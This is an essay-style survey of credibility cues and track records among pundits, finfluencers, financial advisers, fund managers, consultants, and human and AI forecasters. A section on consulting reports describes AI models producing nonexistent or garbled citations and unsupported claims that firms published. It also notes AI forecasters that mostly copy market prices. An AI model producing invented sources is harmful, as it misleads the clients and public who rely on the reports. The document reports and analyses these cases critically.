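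The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because believers in different big ideas make different mistakes. Viewers usually miss the benefit of this averaging because a news program tends to have room for only one or two hedgehogs.

Detail is another cue that can mislead. Tetlock asked some of the experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the question into specific scenarios with particular election results, referendum votes and recessions. The scenario probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes, who did worst. A specific story is less likely than a vaguer one that includes it, but it is easier to picture and makes the teller sound knowledgeable.

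The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins summarizes, thinks the test was unfair to experts. The questions were hard, and the chimp chose from three sensible answers, so experts couldn't show their advantage on easier questions that laypeople still get wrong. The experts may also have rushed, since nothing depended on their answers. Both points could raise one's opinion of experts in general, as could Tetlock's later tournaments, which found some consistently good forecasters. But neither point explains why hedgehogs did worse than foxes in the same survey.

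### Stock pickers

Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social media site where investors discuss shares. The paper calls these users financial influencers, though most had few followers. The median was 10, the average about 1,000 and the highest nearly 490,000.

They estimated skill in three steps.

1. An algorithm labels each post positive, negative or neutral about a share. About three quarters are neutral and do not count as advice.
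2. For the rest, the researchers take the share's return over the next 20 trading days and subtract the return that a standard model of the market would predict. If a share then beats the prediction by 3%, a user who praised it gets +3 and one who criticized it gets −3. Each user's average is a first, rough measure of skill.
3. Luck distorts these averages badly. The median user's was −0.37% a month, but its typical standard error was 2.9 percentage points. The researchers therefore estimate skill for the whole crowd at once. They assume that each user's true skill is positive, zero or negative, add random luck, and look for the mix of types that best fits all the averages together.

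The averages of 19.5% of users differed from zero at the 5% significance level. If everyone were guessing, only about 5% would, so luck alone cannot explain the spread.

| Type of user | Share | Average monthly return, relative to the market model |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0% |
| Negatively skilled | 55% | −2.3% |

Anyone who lost 2.3% every month would be down 24% after a year. A small group accounts for much of the 2.3% average. Most of the negatively skilled lose around 1% a month, while roughly one user in ten loses around 8%.

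The estimate is least reliable at the boundary between no skill and negative skill, because records this noisy cannot distinguish a true result of zero from one of −0.1%. The model may also mistake some luck for positive or negative skill, because a user's repeated posts about the same share are not independent calls. It is better at estimating the size of each group than at identifying who belongs to it. It puts 28% of users in the skilled group, but fewer than 3% are unambiguously skilled.

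Skilled users had fewer followers than the others. Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers in February 2018, after the last post in their sample, which gave readers some time to discover who was good. Skilled users also posted less and were less positive. Negatively skilled users tended to chase shares that had just risen, and less skilled users in general posted more around price peaks.

Readers can see all of these habits, and Kakhbod and colleagues think readers ignore this useful information. Each habit is a weak clue, though. Someone who posted ten times as often was only 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. Readers would learn more from a list of past calls and their results.

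Contributors may do better on sites that vet them. Kakhbod and colleagues cite separate estimates that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, which screens its articles, and 94% of professional analysts can predict returns. These studies used different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Advisers with a disciplinary record

Anyone can look up a US financial adviser's disciplinary record on BrokerCheck, a website run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal offenses, regulatory offenses and disputes resolved in the customer's favor. Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Between a quarter and a third of those were repeat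 offenders, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct.

Employers reacted to misconduct, and about half of the advisers who committed it had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more offenders and fired fewer of them. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) estimates that about 75% of offenders were still working in the industry a year later.

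Clients can thus check records that predict misconduct for free, but many apparently don't. Egan and colleagues suggest that some clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them, and that some firms specialize in such clients. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary savers, and its rate is 19% higher in counties with below-average incomes and education. These findings support the explanation only indirectly, because they concern where misconduct happens rather than what clients know.

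Checking an adviser's misconduct record is useful mainly because clients have alternatives, although a clean record is no evidence of skill. If 1% of advisers commit misconduct in a given year, a past offender has about a 5% chance of doing so. Most past offenders would not reoffend that year, but clients can avoid the higher risk because there are about 13 advisers with clean records for every one without.

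Advisers can also give bad advice without breaking any rule. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained shoppers to consult advisers. The shoppers made more than 250 visits in the Boston area (Schoar, 2015, *Middle Class Economics Forum*). Some had mistaken ideas, such as wanting to buy whatever had recently gone up or keeping their savings in their employer's shares. Others already had a diversified set of cheap index funds, as a textbook would recommend.

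The advisers generally failed to correct the mistakes, and they encouraged shoppers who wanted to chase past returns. They recommended index funds in only 7.5% of visits and strongly pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, in half. They urged even shoppers who already had index funds to switch, so they seem to have agreed with shoppers mainly when it helped to sell something.

Advisers with a legal duty to act in the client's interest gave better advice than those registered only as brokers. The duty may not be the whole reason, because people who choose that work may differ from brokers in other ways. Telling clients about conflicts of interest seems to help less. Schoar says that when Germany made advisers explain how they earned their money, it had no noticeable effect, because it is easy to overwhelm clients with information.

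### What followers may want

The field data are correlations, so they don't show that a cue caused anyone to follow an adviser. The laboratory experiments do show this for confidence. On StockTwits, for example, frequent posts may attract followers because more people see them, whether or not readers take them as a sign of skill. A growing audience may also encourage a user to post more. And a user with real information may post rarely because good opportunities are rare.

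Followers may not be looking for accuracy. Following someone on StockTwits is free and doesn't require buying any shares. Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026) attributes popularity to frequent and entertaining posts. This is plausible, but the study measured only how often people posted and how optimistic they were, so it didn't test whether entertaining posts attract followers. Some followers want the company of people who share their views. Kakhbod and colleagues cite research in which self-declared optimists about a share mostly followed other optimists, and pessimists mostly followed pessimists.

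Others may be paying for reassurance. Kakhbod and colleagues think an argument by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny about professional money managers could extend to people on social media. Suppose a nervous saver would otherwise keep her money in an account that pays 1%. An adviser with no special skill persuades her to buy shares that return an average of 6% a year, and charges 1.5%. She ends up with 4.5%, so she gains from trusting him, although a cheap index fund would have been better still. This is a reasonable defense of a dull, expensive adviser, but not of one whose picks lose 2.3% a month.

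A platform could test these explanations by showing a random half of its users each poster's track record. If those users stopped following the worst posters, they had probably wanted accuracy but couldn't judge it; otherwise, they probably wanted something else.

### How to manufacture a track record

Such a test would require honest records, and an adviser can produce an impressive record without any skill. In the classic method, a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that the stock market will rise next month and half that it will fall. A month later he writes only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and splits them in the same way. After ten months and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten forecasts, all correct.

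That person may reason that a coin-flipper would get ten out of ten only once in 1,024 attempts, which is much stronger evidence than the 5% test used earlier requires. But the scheme was certain to produce one such person, so the record is worthless as evidence. Even skilled forecasters don't usually have perfect records. One who is right 60% of the time gets ten in a row only about once in 165 attempts.

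The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,024 newsletter writers each make a monthly prediction by flipping a coin, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will have a perfect record after ten months. A writer with that record may believe he has talent, and journalists who interview him will not think to interview the other 1,023.

In a practice called incubation, a fund company starts several funds privately with a little of its own money and later opens only the successful ones to the public. Suppose a company with no skill starts five funds, and their yearly returns vary independently around the market's with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After three years, the best of the five will on average have beaten the market by 6.7 points a year. Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that incubated funds outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjustment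 for risk, and that they attracted more money when they opened. The outperformance then disappeared, as one would expect if much of it was luck.

Records can also change after the fact. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of a standard database of stock analysts' recommendations, obtained between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched entries differed from one copy to the next. Some recommendations had changed, others had appeared or vanished, and some had lost the analyst's name. The changes clustered by the analyst's reputation and the boldness of the recommendation, and they affected tests of whether individual analysts have lasting skill. This does not prove that anyone meant to flatter the analysts, but it would have misled a client who relied on the database.

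BrokerCheck has a similar weakness. Brokers can ask to have a complaint erased, which protects them against false accusations. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had complaints erased were about three times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, so at least some of those complaints would have been useful to clients. Because Egan and colleagues took their data from BrokerCheck, their figures omit complaints erased before they collected it, and the true share of advisers with past misconduct is probably above 7%.

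All of these methods depend on hiding failures. The remedy is a complete register, kept by someone other than the adviser, with every entry made before the outcome is known. The swindler would have to register all 1,024 first letters, and a fund company would have to list each fund on the day it started. Databases would need dated copies that nobody can edit. LeCompte describes a version of this idea in Tetlock's book, a public clearinghouse that would score individual experts' forecasts.

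Registers have drawbacks besides the expense of running them. If nobody can erase a complaint, false ones will stay on some honest advisers' records. Advisers with bad records may start again under another name. Registers also only help clients who check them, and experience with BrokerCheck suggests that many won't.

A complete register also shows the client how many candidates she is choosing from, so she needs a longer record from each to account for that number. With the earlier figure of about 153 calls, each coin-flipper had a 5% chance of passing, so about five out of 100 would pass. To keep the chance that any of the 100 passes at roughly 5%, she has to allow each one only a 0.05% chance, which takes about 423 calls by the same formula.

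### Genuine returns without skill

A complete register does not protect against a fund manager who reports every return truthfully but takes a risk that has not yet gone wrong. Suppose he runs a £100 million fund and sells contracts that will pay out £111 million in total if share prices fall sharply within the year, which has a 10% chance of happening. A fair price for these contracts is about £11 million. Nine times in ten, prices do not fall sharply, the fund grows by 11%, and he takes 20% of the year's gain as his fee. Otherwise, the buyers of the contracts take everything in the fund.

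This is a fair bet, so on average it earns the investors nothing. But a manager's chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a hundred managers make this bet independently, about 59 of them will have gained 11% every year for five years, with no bad year to arouse suspicion. About 35 will still have perfect records after ten years.

The bet is profitable for the manager, who earns a fee of £2.2 million in each good year. If investors withdraw their gains, so that every year starts with £100 million, he can expect to collect about £8.1 million over five years. The investors pay all of it, since the bet itself produces nothing.

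Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, prove that managers without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance and capture a sizable part of the fees intended for skilled managers. Postponing fees helps only a little. Suppose investors hold back all fees for five years and cancel them if the fund fails. The manager still has a 59% chance of receiving £11 million, so his expected income falls only from £8.1 million to £6.5 million.

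Penalties for losses are stronger, but they also hurt skilled managers. If the manager has to pay 20% of any loss, just as he receives 20% of any gain, he owes £20 million if the fund fails. A 10% chance of losing £20 million cancels out a 90% chance of earning £2.2 million, so on average he no longer profits from the bet. To make this threat credible, he must deposit the £20 million in advance in a safe account, which in this simplified example pays no interest.

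A skilled manager who can earn 11% a year without hidden risks has to make the same deposit. If she invested that £20 million herself, she would earn £2.2 million, the same as her fee for running the fund. She therefore gains nothing by taking the job, because the penalty that removes the unskilled manager's profit also removes hers. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* shows more generally that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone.

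A smaller penalty would keep more skilled managers but deter fewer unskilled ones. Investors could also require the manager to put his own savings into the fund, but he could protect himself by privately buying the same contracts the fund sells. Young and Foster (2008) conclude in *The Hedge Fund Game*, an earlier version of the work, that neither an ownership stake nor penalties can fully solve the problem, because of the nature of the derivatives market.

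Foster and Young note that it is easier to measure performance than to pay managers for it, because some performance measures resist manipulation. For example, a measure based on the logarithm of the fund's value would give ruin an infinitely bad score, much as the logarithmic score does to a forecaster who was certain and wrong. The manager's bet would therefore have a terrible expected score. But no contract can make him pay an infinite penalty, and his actual score would look excellent until the fund failed.

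Letting investors see the manager's positions and strategy as well as his returns helps. Anyone who knew that the fund had promised to pay out £111 million after a sharp fall in prices could work out where the steady 11% came from. But a manager with a good idea then has to reveal it to people who might copy it. Investors also have to understand the contracts, and many of them hired a manager because they could not judge such things themselves.

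## Interviews and case reports from management consulting

Management consultants, who advise organizations on mergers, costs and strategy, seldom have a performance figure comparable to the returns a fund manager has to report. Most of the evidence on how they win trust therefore comes from people who have worked alongside them and from published reports that turned out to be faulty.

### Why consulting leaves no scored record

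Consultants rarely commit to a forecast. *Communicating Credibility by Expert Service Workers* (Chong and Bourgoin, 2020) compares management consultants with newspaper book critics. Chong interviewed 40 critics. Bourgoin spent 21 months as a participant observer in a French firm of 160 consultants, which they call ConsultCorp, and talked informally with 52 of its employees. One partner told him that consultants shouldn't give opinions, only options and scenarios drawn from the data. If a consultant describes three scenarios without giving probabilities, one of them will probably resemble what happens, and nobody can compute a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts.

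Clients also can't see what would have happened without the consultants. Suppose a retailer's annual profit rises from £20 million to £24 million after consultants reorganize its purchasing. If similar retailers' profits rose by 15% that year, £3 million of the gain would probably have come anyway, leaving £1 million. The retailer's own managers might have made some of the same changes, so the consultants' contribution could be well under £1 million.

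The consultant and the client share responsibility for the result. The client supplies much of the information, helps shape the findings and carries out the plan. If the plan fails, the consultant can blame the execution and the client can blame the plan. Chong and Bourgoin report that projects are ultimately judged by "client satisfaction".

Companies keep any remaining evidence confidential. A company won't want to tell its shareholders that it wasted £2 million on bad advice, or help its competitors by revealing advice that was profitable.

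Consultants could still build a scored record of forecasts. For example, a consultant could forecast a 70% chance that purchasing costs will fall by at least 5% within a year, compared with a division left alone. One project yields only a few such forecasts, but a large firm could collect the 150 or so that a client needs fairly quickly. But no firm has much reason to publish its record while its rivals publish nothing.

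### Trust, networks and selective hiring

*Bridging Uncertainty in Management Consulting* (Armbrüster and Glückler, 2003) argues that consulting firms compete less on price or measurable quality than on experience-based trust and networked reputation. Experience-based trust leads clients to rehire consultants they were happy with. Networked reputation brings in new clients through word of mouth between people who already trust each other.

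A recommendation from a friend who has hired a consulting firm has some value, because the firm did not choose her as it chooses the references in its brochure, and she risks annoying the person she advises if the consultants prove useless. She can say whether they worked hard, kept secrets and got on with her staff. But, like the next client, she has no comparison case to show what would have happened without their advice, so she knows little about whether it was right.

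*Rationality and Its Symbols* (Armbrüster, 2004) adds that consulting firms' demanding recruitment works as a symbol of quality. Clients can't assess the analysis, but they know the firm turns away most applicants and makes the rest solve business problems in interviews. This cue is fairly hard to fake, because a weak firm would struggle to attract enough good applicants to reject. It is evidence that the consultants are clever, but not that their advice works.

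ConsultCorp's proposals include no names or photographs, only "types of profile", such as a manager with an MBA and six to ten years' experience. So the client can't look up the past work of the people it is hiring, even informally, and has to trust the firm's name.

### Showing the method, hiding the author

Chong and Bourgoin identify two tactics that consultants and critics share. The first, which they call transparency, is showing the client how the adviser reached a conclusion. In a project on a newly merged hospital, ConsultCorp divided the question into friction between departments and the performance of each department, then subdivided these into processes, tools, staff and so on. A partner explained that clients who don't understand how the consultants reached their answer probably won't be receptive to it. Another consultant described writing down every definition, hypothesis and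 source "so we were always covered".

This openness lets a client object, but Chong and Bourgoin find that it works mainly by getting the client to see the problem as the consultant does. A client who has agreed that the hospital's trouble is friction and weak departments will find a remedy for those convincing, and may never ask whether the merger was a mistake.

The second tactic is "distanciation", or separating the verdict from the person who gives it. Critics read a book a second time to test whether their first reaction was only personal taste. Consultants rely on the firm's brand, quantitative methods and slides. Chong and Bourgoin call the quantitative methods "quasi-scientific" because they use the apparatus of science with much less concern for rigor. ConsultCorp also keeps a library of ready-made slides that have worked before.

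Consultants also distance themselves by discussing the findings with the client over several rounds and building the client's own views into them. Chong and Bourgoin think they do this in good faith, to test ideas against people who know the organization. That is plausible, since employees can spot mistakes an outsider would miss. But the discussions test whether the client will accept a conclusion, and a client may accept one because it is familiar. In the economics quiz described earlier, most people likewise chose the adviser who agreed with them.

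Good and bad consultants could use both tactics equally well. Bourgoin observed three projects at one firm and did not measure what happened to the clients afterwards, so the study can't show which kind of consultant relies on these tactics more.

### False and garbled footnotes

Consultants can use footnotes to display their research and to attribute their claims to somebody else. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders tried to follow the footnotes in several consulting firms' reports and found that many did not lead to a source.

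Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government $290,000 for a 237-page report on welfare compliance. A researcher noticed that it cited nonexistent papers and included a nonexistent quote from a court judgment. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the firm issued a revised version disclosing the use of an OpenAI model, said the changes did not affect the findings, and had to refund part of the fee.

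In November 2025, the *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, found similar errors in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care staffing. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly $1.6 million for it. The report cited a paper that does not exist and listed a nursing professor as one of its authors, along with six other people, only three of whom she had ever worked with. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations, saying that it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations" and that correcting them would not change the findings. Nobody had announced a refund when Paoli wrote.

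This defense is awkward for the firm. The *Independent* found that Deloitte had used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. If removing a source changes nothing, the conclusion didn't rest on it, and the footnote only made the conclusion look better supported than it was.

The next cases come from *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations by GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations. The series covers a KPMG report from October 2025 on how companies use AI agents. Only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Of the other 40, 28 were garbled versions of real sources, usually with a paraphrased title, and 12 were too vague to trace, so it would be wrong to say that KPMG invented all 40.

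GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims they were cited for. Its verdicts can be sorted by whether the citation was accurate.

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled but traceable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

In this small number of cases, an accurate footnote did not indicate that a claim was well supported. One source cited for a claim about AI agents at a Dutch telecoms company was about human agents. Another, cited for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway, was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

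The Financial Times verified the errors in KPMG's AI report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all told the newspaper that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG removed the report and began an investigation (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). The extent of AI's role remains unconfirmed (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1563*, 2026).

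In four reports by PwC Middle East, GPTZero found only four citations that met its definition of a fake. The unsupported claims were more serious. In one report, PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using "Citizen Pulse", its system for analyzing feedback from citizens. None of the cited sources supported this, and GPTZero found little sign that the system existed outside the report, though PwC's Australian firm had once run surveys under that name. One web address in the footnotes contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. The Financial Times also verified these findings, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. The direct cost was probably small, because there was no fee to refund for marketing documents meant to "drum up consulting work" (The Irish Times, *PwC published ‘thought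 leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*, 2026).

GPTZero profits from alarm about false citations, and its articles end by advertising its tool. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim that the tool is more than 99% accurate. GPTZero says the tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but raises false alarms more often than it misses flaws, because it flags any citation it can't find online. If it flagged 10% of sound citations, then in a report with 98 sound citations and two fakes it would flag about 12, of which about ten would be sound. GPTZero says it checks flagged citations by hand. The confirmations by the Financial Times and the organizations KPMG described are better evidence than the tool's output.

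In a November 2026 case, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) calls them all fake in its headline but explains that some were real publications with a wrong title, date or author, so the number of fake citations depends on whether these count. Only one of the papers, on African agriculture, was an official Accenture publication. The company blamed human error in that paper, said it had found no evidence that AI was responsible, and declined to explain how it knew. Human error is possible, since people made citation errors before AI existed. But the Financial Times also found claims in the paper that it said the cited sources did not support, and such claims would mislead readers whether a person or AI made the mistake.

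### When a footnote costs almost nothing

Footnotes used to be a useful credibility cue because they took work. If finding, reading and recording a source takes 20 minutes of a consultant's time at £150 an hour, 45 footnotes cost £2,250. A consultant could always invent sources, but making up 45 plausible titles, authors and journals was also tedious, and hard to do by accident. So readers could assume that somebody had at least handled the sources.

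An AI model can produce all 45 in seconds, and a consultant who doesn't check them may not know that any are false. A consultant can also now write a claim first and then ask a model for something to cite, although readers assume that the writer read the source before making the claim.

Checking sources has also become easier, though not equally for every kind of error. Software can search for a title in a moment, but finding out whether the source supports the claim requires reading it. KPMG's accurate footnotes show why a title search isn't enough. The experiment with random links under chatbot answers suggests that few readers do even the easy check.

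Citations are still a useful credibility cue in some fields. A study in *The Lancet*, cited by Raconteur, found that the frequency of fabricated citations in biomedical papers rose 12-fold between 2023 and early 2026, but only about 57 papers in 10,000 contained any. By contrast, GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in a 2025 EY Canada report were to nonexistent sources.

Real sources can also repeat a false claim after it is published. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and GPTZero found chatbots repeating its contents. A client who looks for confirmation may then find several pages making the same claim, all copied from the same mistake.

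### What clients buy, and whether it works

We cannot tell from these cases how good consulting is on average. GPTZero found the faulty reports with an automated search for suspicious citations, so their share depends on how many reports it searched. Ten faulty reports would suggest an industry-wide problem if it searched 50, but only a few careless teams if it searched 5,000. Firms may also take less care over marketing than over paid work, and a report with false footnotes can still give sound advice.

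Some clients hire consultants mainly for legitimacy or temporary staff rather than advice. A board that has already decided to close a factory may want a respected outsider to endorse the decision, and a ministry short of analysts may need help for six months. Forecasting accuracy is a poor measure of either service. But a client who buys legitimacy is paying for the credibility cues themselves, and the people those cues are meant to persuade, such as employees or voters, have even less chance to check the work than the client does.

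Ordinary consulting projects lack the comparison case that researchers need to measure whether advice helps. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) created one in *Does Management Matter?*, an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai. They hired an international consulting firm and chose at random which plants got its full help. Fourteen plants received a month of diagnosis and four months of help in adopting 38 practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on schedule and keeping track of stock. Six control plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity in the fully advised plants rose by 17% in the first year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that profit rose by about $300,000 a year, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates.

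This is much stronger evidence than a satisfied client's word, and it shows that consultants can be worth their fee. But the plants were few, their owners had volunteered, and many had lacked basic routines. The researchers also paid the consultants and measured the results, which gave the consultants less reason than usual to flatter the owners. Advising a bank on a merger is also very different work from helping a plant keep a log of defects. When some of the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment began, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still well ahead of the control plants.

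The owners could have bought the same help years earlier. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was lack of information. Owners had not heard of some of the practices and doubted that other practices would be profitable. Clients who cannot judge advice may therefore lose money by turning down good consultants as well as by hiring bad ones.

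## Forecasting tournaments for people and AI

Management consultants seldom state probabilities, and nobody scores them when they do. In a forecasting tournament, organizers put the same questions to many forecasters, record the answers before anyone knows the outcomes, and score them all by the same rule. Some tournaments have run long enough to show whether the best forecasters keep outperforming the rest.

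### From question to score

Organizers have to word each question so that nobody can argue about the answer afterwards. The Good Judgment Project was a university team in a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011. It asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012", rather than whether Italy's government was in trouble.

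Forecasters gave a probability and could revise it until the question closed. Each forecaster's penalty was her Brier score averaged over the days the question was open. People could pick easy questions, so *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

A precisely worded question can also fail to measure what a client cares about. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman, caught fishing illegally, killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. The killing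 resolved the question as yes, although a client worried about a naval clash would probably not have had this kind of event in mind. Trained teams scored worse on the question than untrained people working alone.

### The Good Judgment Project

The project began its first year with 2,246 people and scored them on 199 questions over two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree but no expertise in world affairs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* lists a filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer among them. Everyone who answered enough questions received the same payment, whatever their accuracy.

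Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to 12 conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others discussed the questions online in teams. After the first year, the researchers selected the five best forecasters from each condition. These 60 people, the top 2%, became "superforecasters" and worked in five teams of 12.

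The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, by when people made the forecast. (They are half the published figures, which use Brier's original scale.)

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
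| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

A later review, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, puts the benefit of training at 6% to 11% a year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the benefit of working in teams at 23%. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is fairly safe to say that the teams and the course, which took only 45 minutes, caused these gains.

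Certainty remained a poor sign of accuracy even here. When forecasters gave a probability of 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row. If the top 60 had simply been lucky in the first year, they would have fallen back to the average in the second. AI Impacts describes some regression, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) also found consistent differences in skill among a wider group of 743 participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts.

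Only part of this persistence was skill that the superforecasters already had. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) cites a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, from Tetlock's book on the project. At that correlation, people in the top 2% would keep about 65% of their lead on average. If scores follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of them would make the top 2% again, far fewer than 70%. The elite teams probably account for much of the difference. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and frequent updating improves a score that is averaged over days. But they were already well ahead in the first week, so updating can't be the whole explanation.

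The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". To measure how much each part contributed, the project would have had to leave a random half of the top 60 forecasters in their old conditions. A client who hires one superforecaster to work alone may therefore get less accurate forecasts than they would expect from the tournament scores.

### AI against superforecasters

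ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or economic statistics. Others come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events. In 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public about 0.121 and the best language models about 0.122.

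The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had closed the gap with superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, which has language models break a question into parts, search for news and combine several forecasts. In a one-sided test of the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

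The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has a reason to object because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but in its original project, working in teams and updating forecasts were both associated with better scores. The 2024 figure therefore probably understates how well a team of superforecasters can predict.

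Good Judgment also points out that AI forecasters can copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Copying a good price earns a good score without insight into the event, and a client could look up the price for free. A better test is whether a forecaster improves on the price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Parity between people and AI on these questions may therefore partly mean that both were close to the market price.

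### AI against Metaculus professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus compares people and AI on the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then compared the bot team's combined forecasts with those of the professionals.

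The score is based on the logarithmic rule. On a yes-or-no question, a team that gives the actual outcome a 60% probability earns 18 points against a team that gives it 50%. The table shows the bot team's average score per question. Figures through spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is calculated from the published p-value.

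| Season | Bot team against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The professionals have led in every season, but by summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. But the result doesn't show that they are equally good, because it is also compatible with a true lead of six points for either side. Six points for the professionals would be nearly a third of their lead in Q2 2025.

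Showing a tie requires setting the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then collecting enough questions for the whole interval to fall within that limit. In spring, the gap between the teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 1,300 such questions, or 13 tournaments the size of spring's. The evidence that the bots have improved since 2025 is much stronger, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart.

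In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Many of the bots are weak, and those built on the same few language models probably make the same mistakes, unlike Tetlock's hedgehogs.

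### Profits that AI forecasting firms report

Firms that sell AI forecasts also cite their trading profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Another said his firm was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims but grants that the second result could be luck.

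Luck could easily produce the second result. If chance alone gave such a portfolio's yearly return a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about one unskilled firm in ten would beat the market by at least 25 points in a given year, and that firm would be the one presenting its results at conferences.

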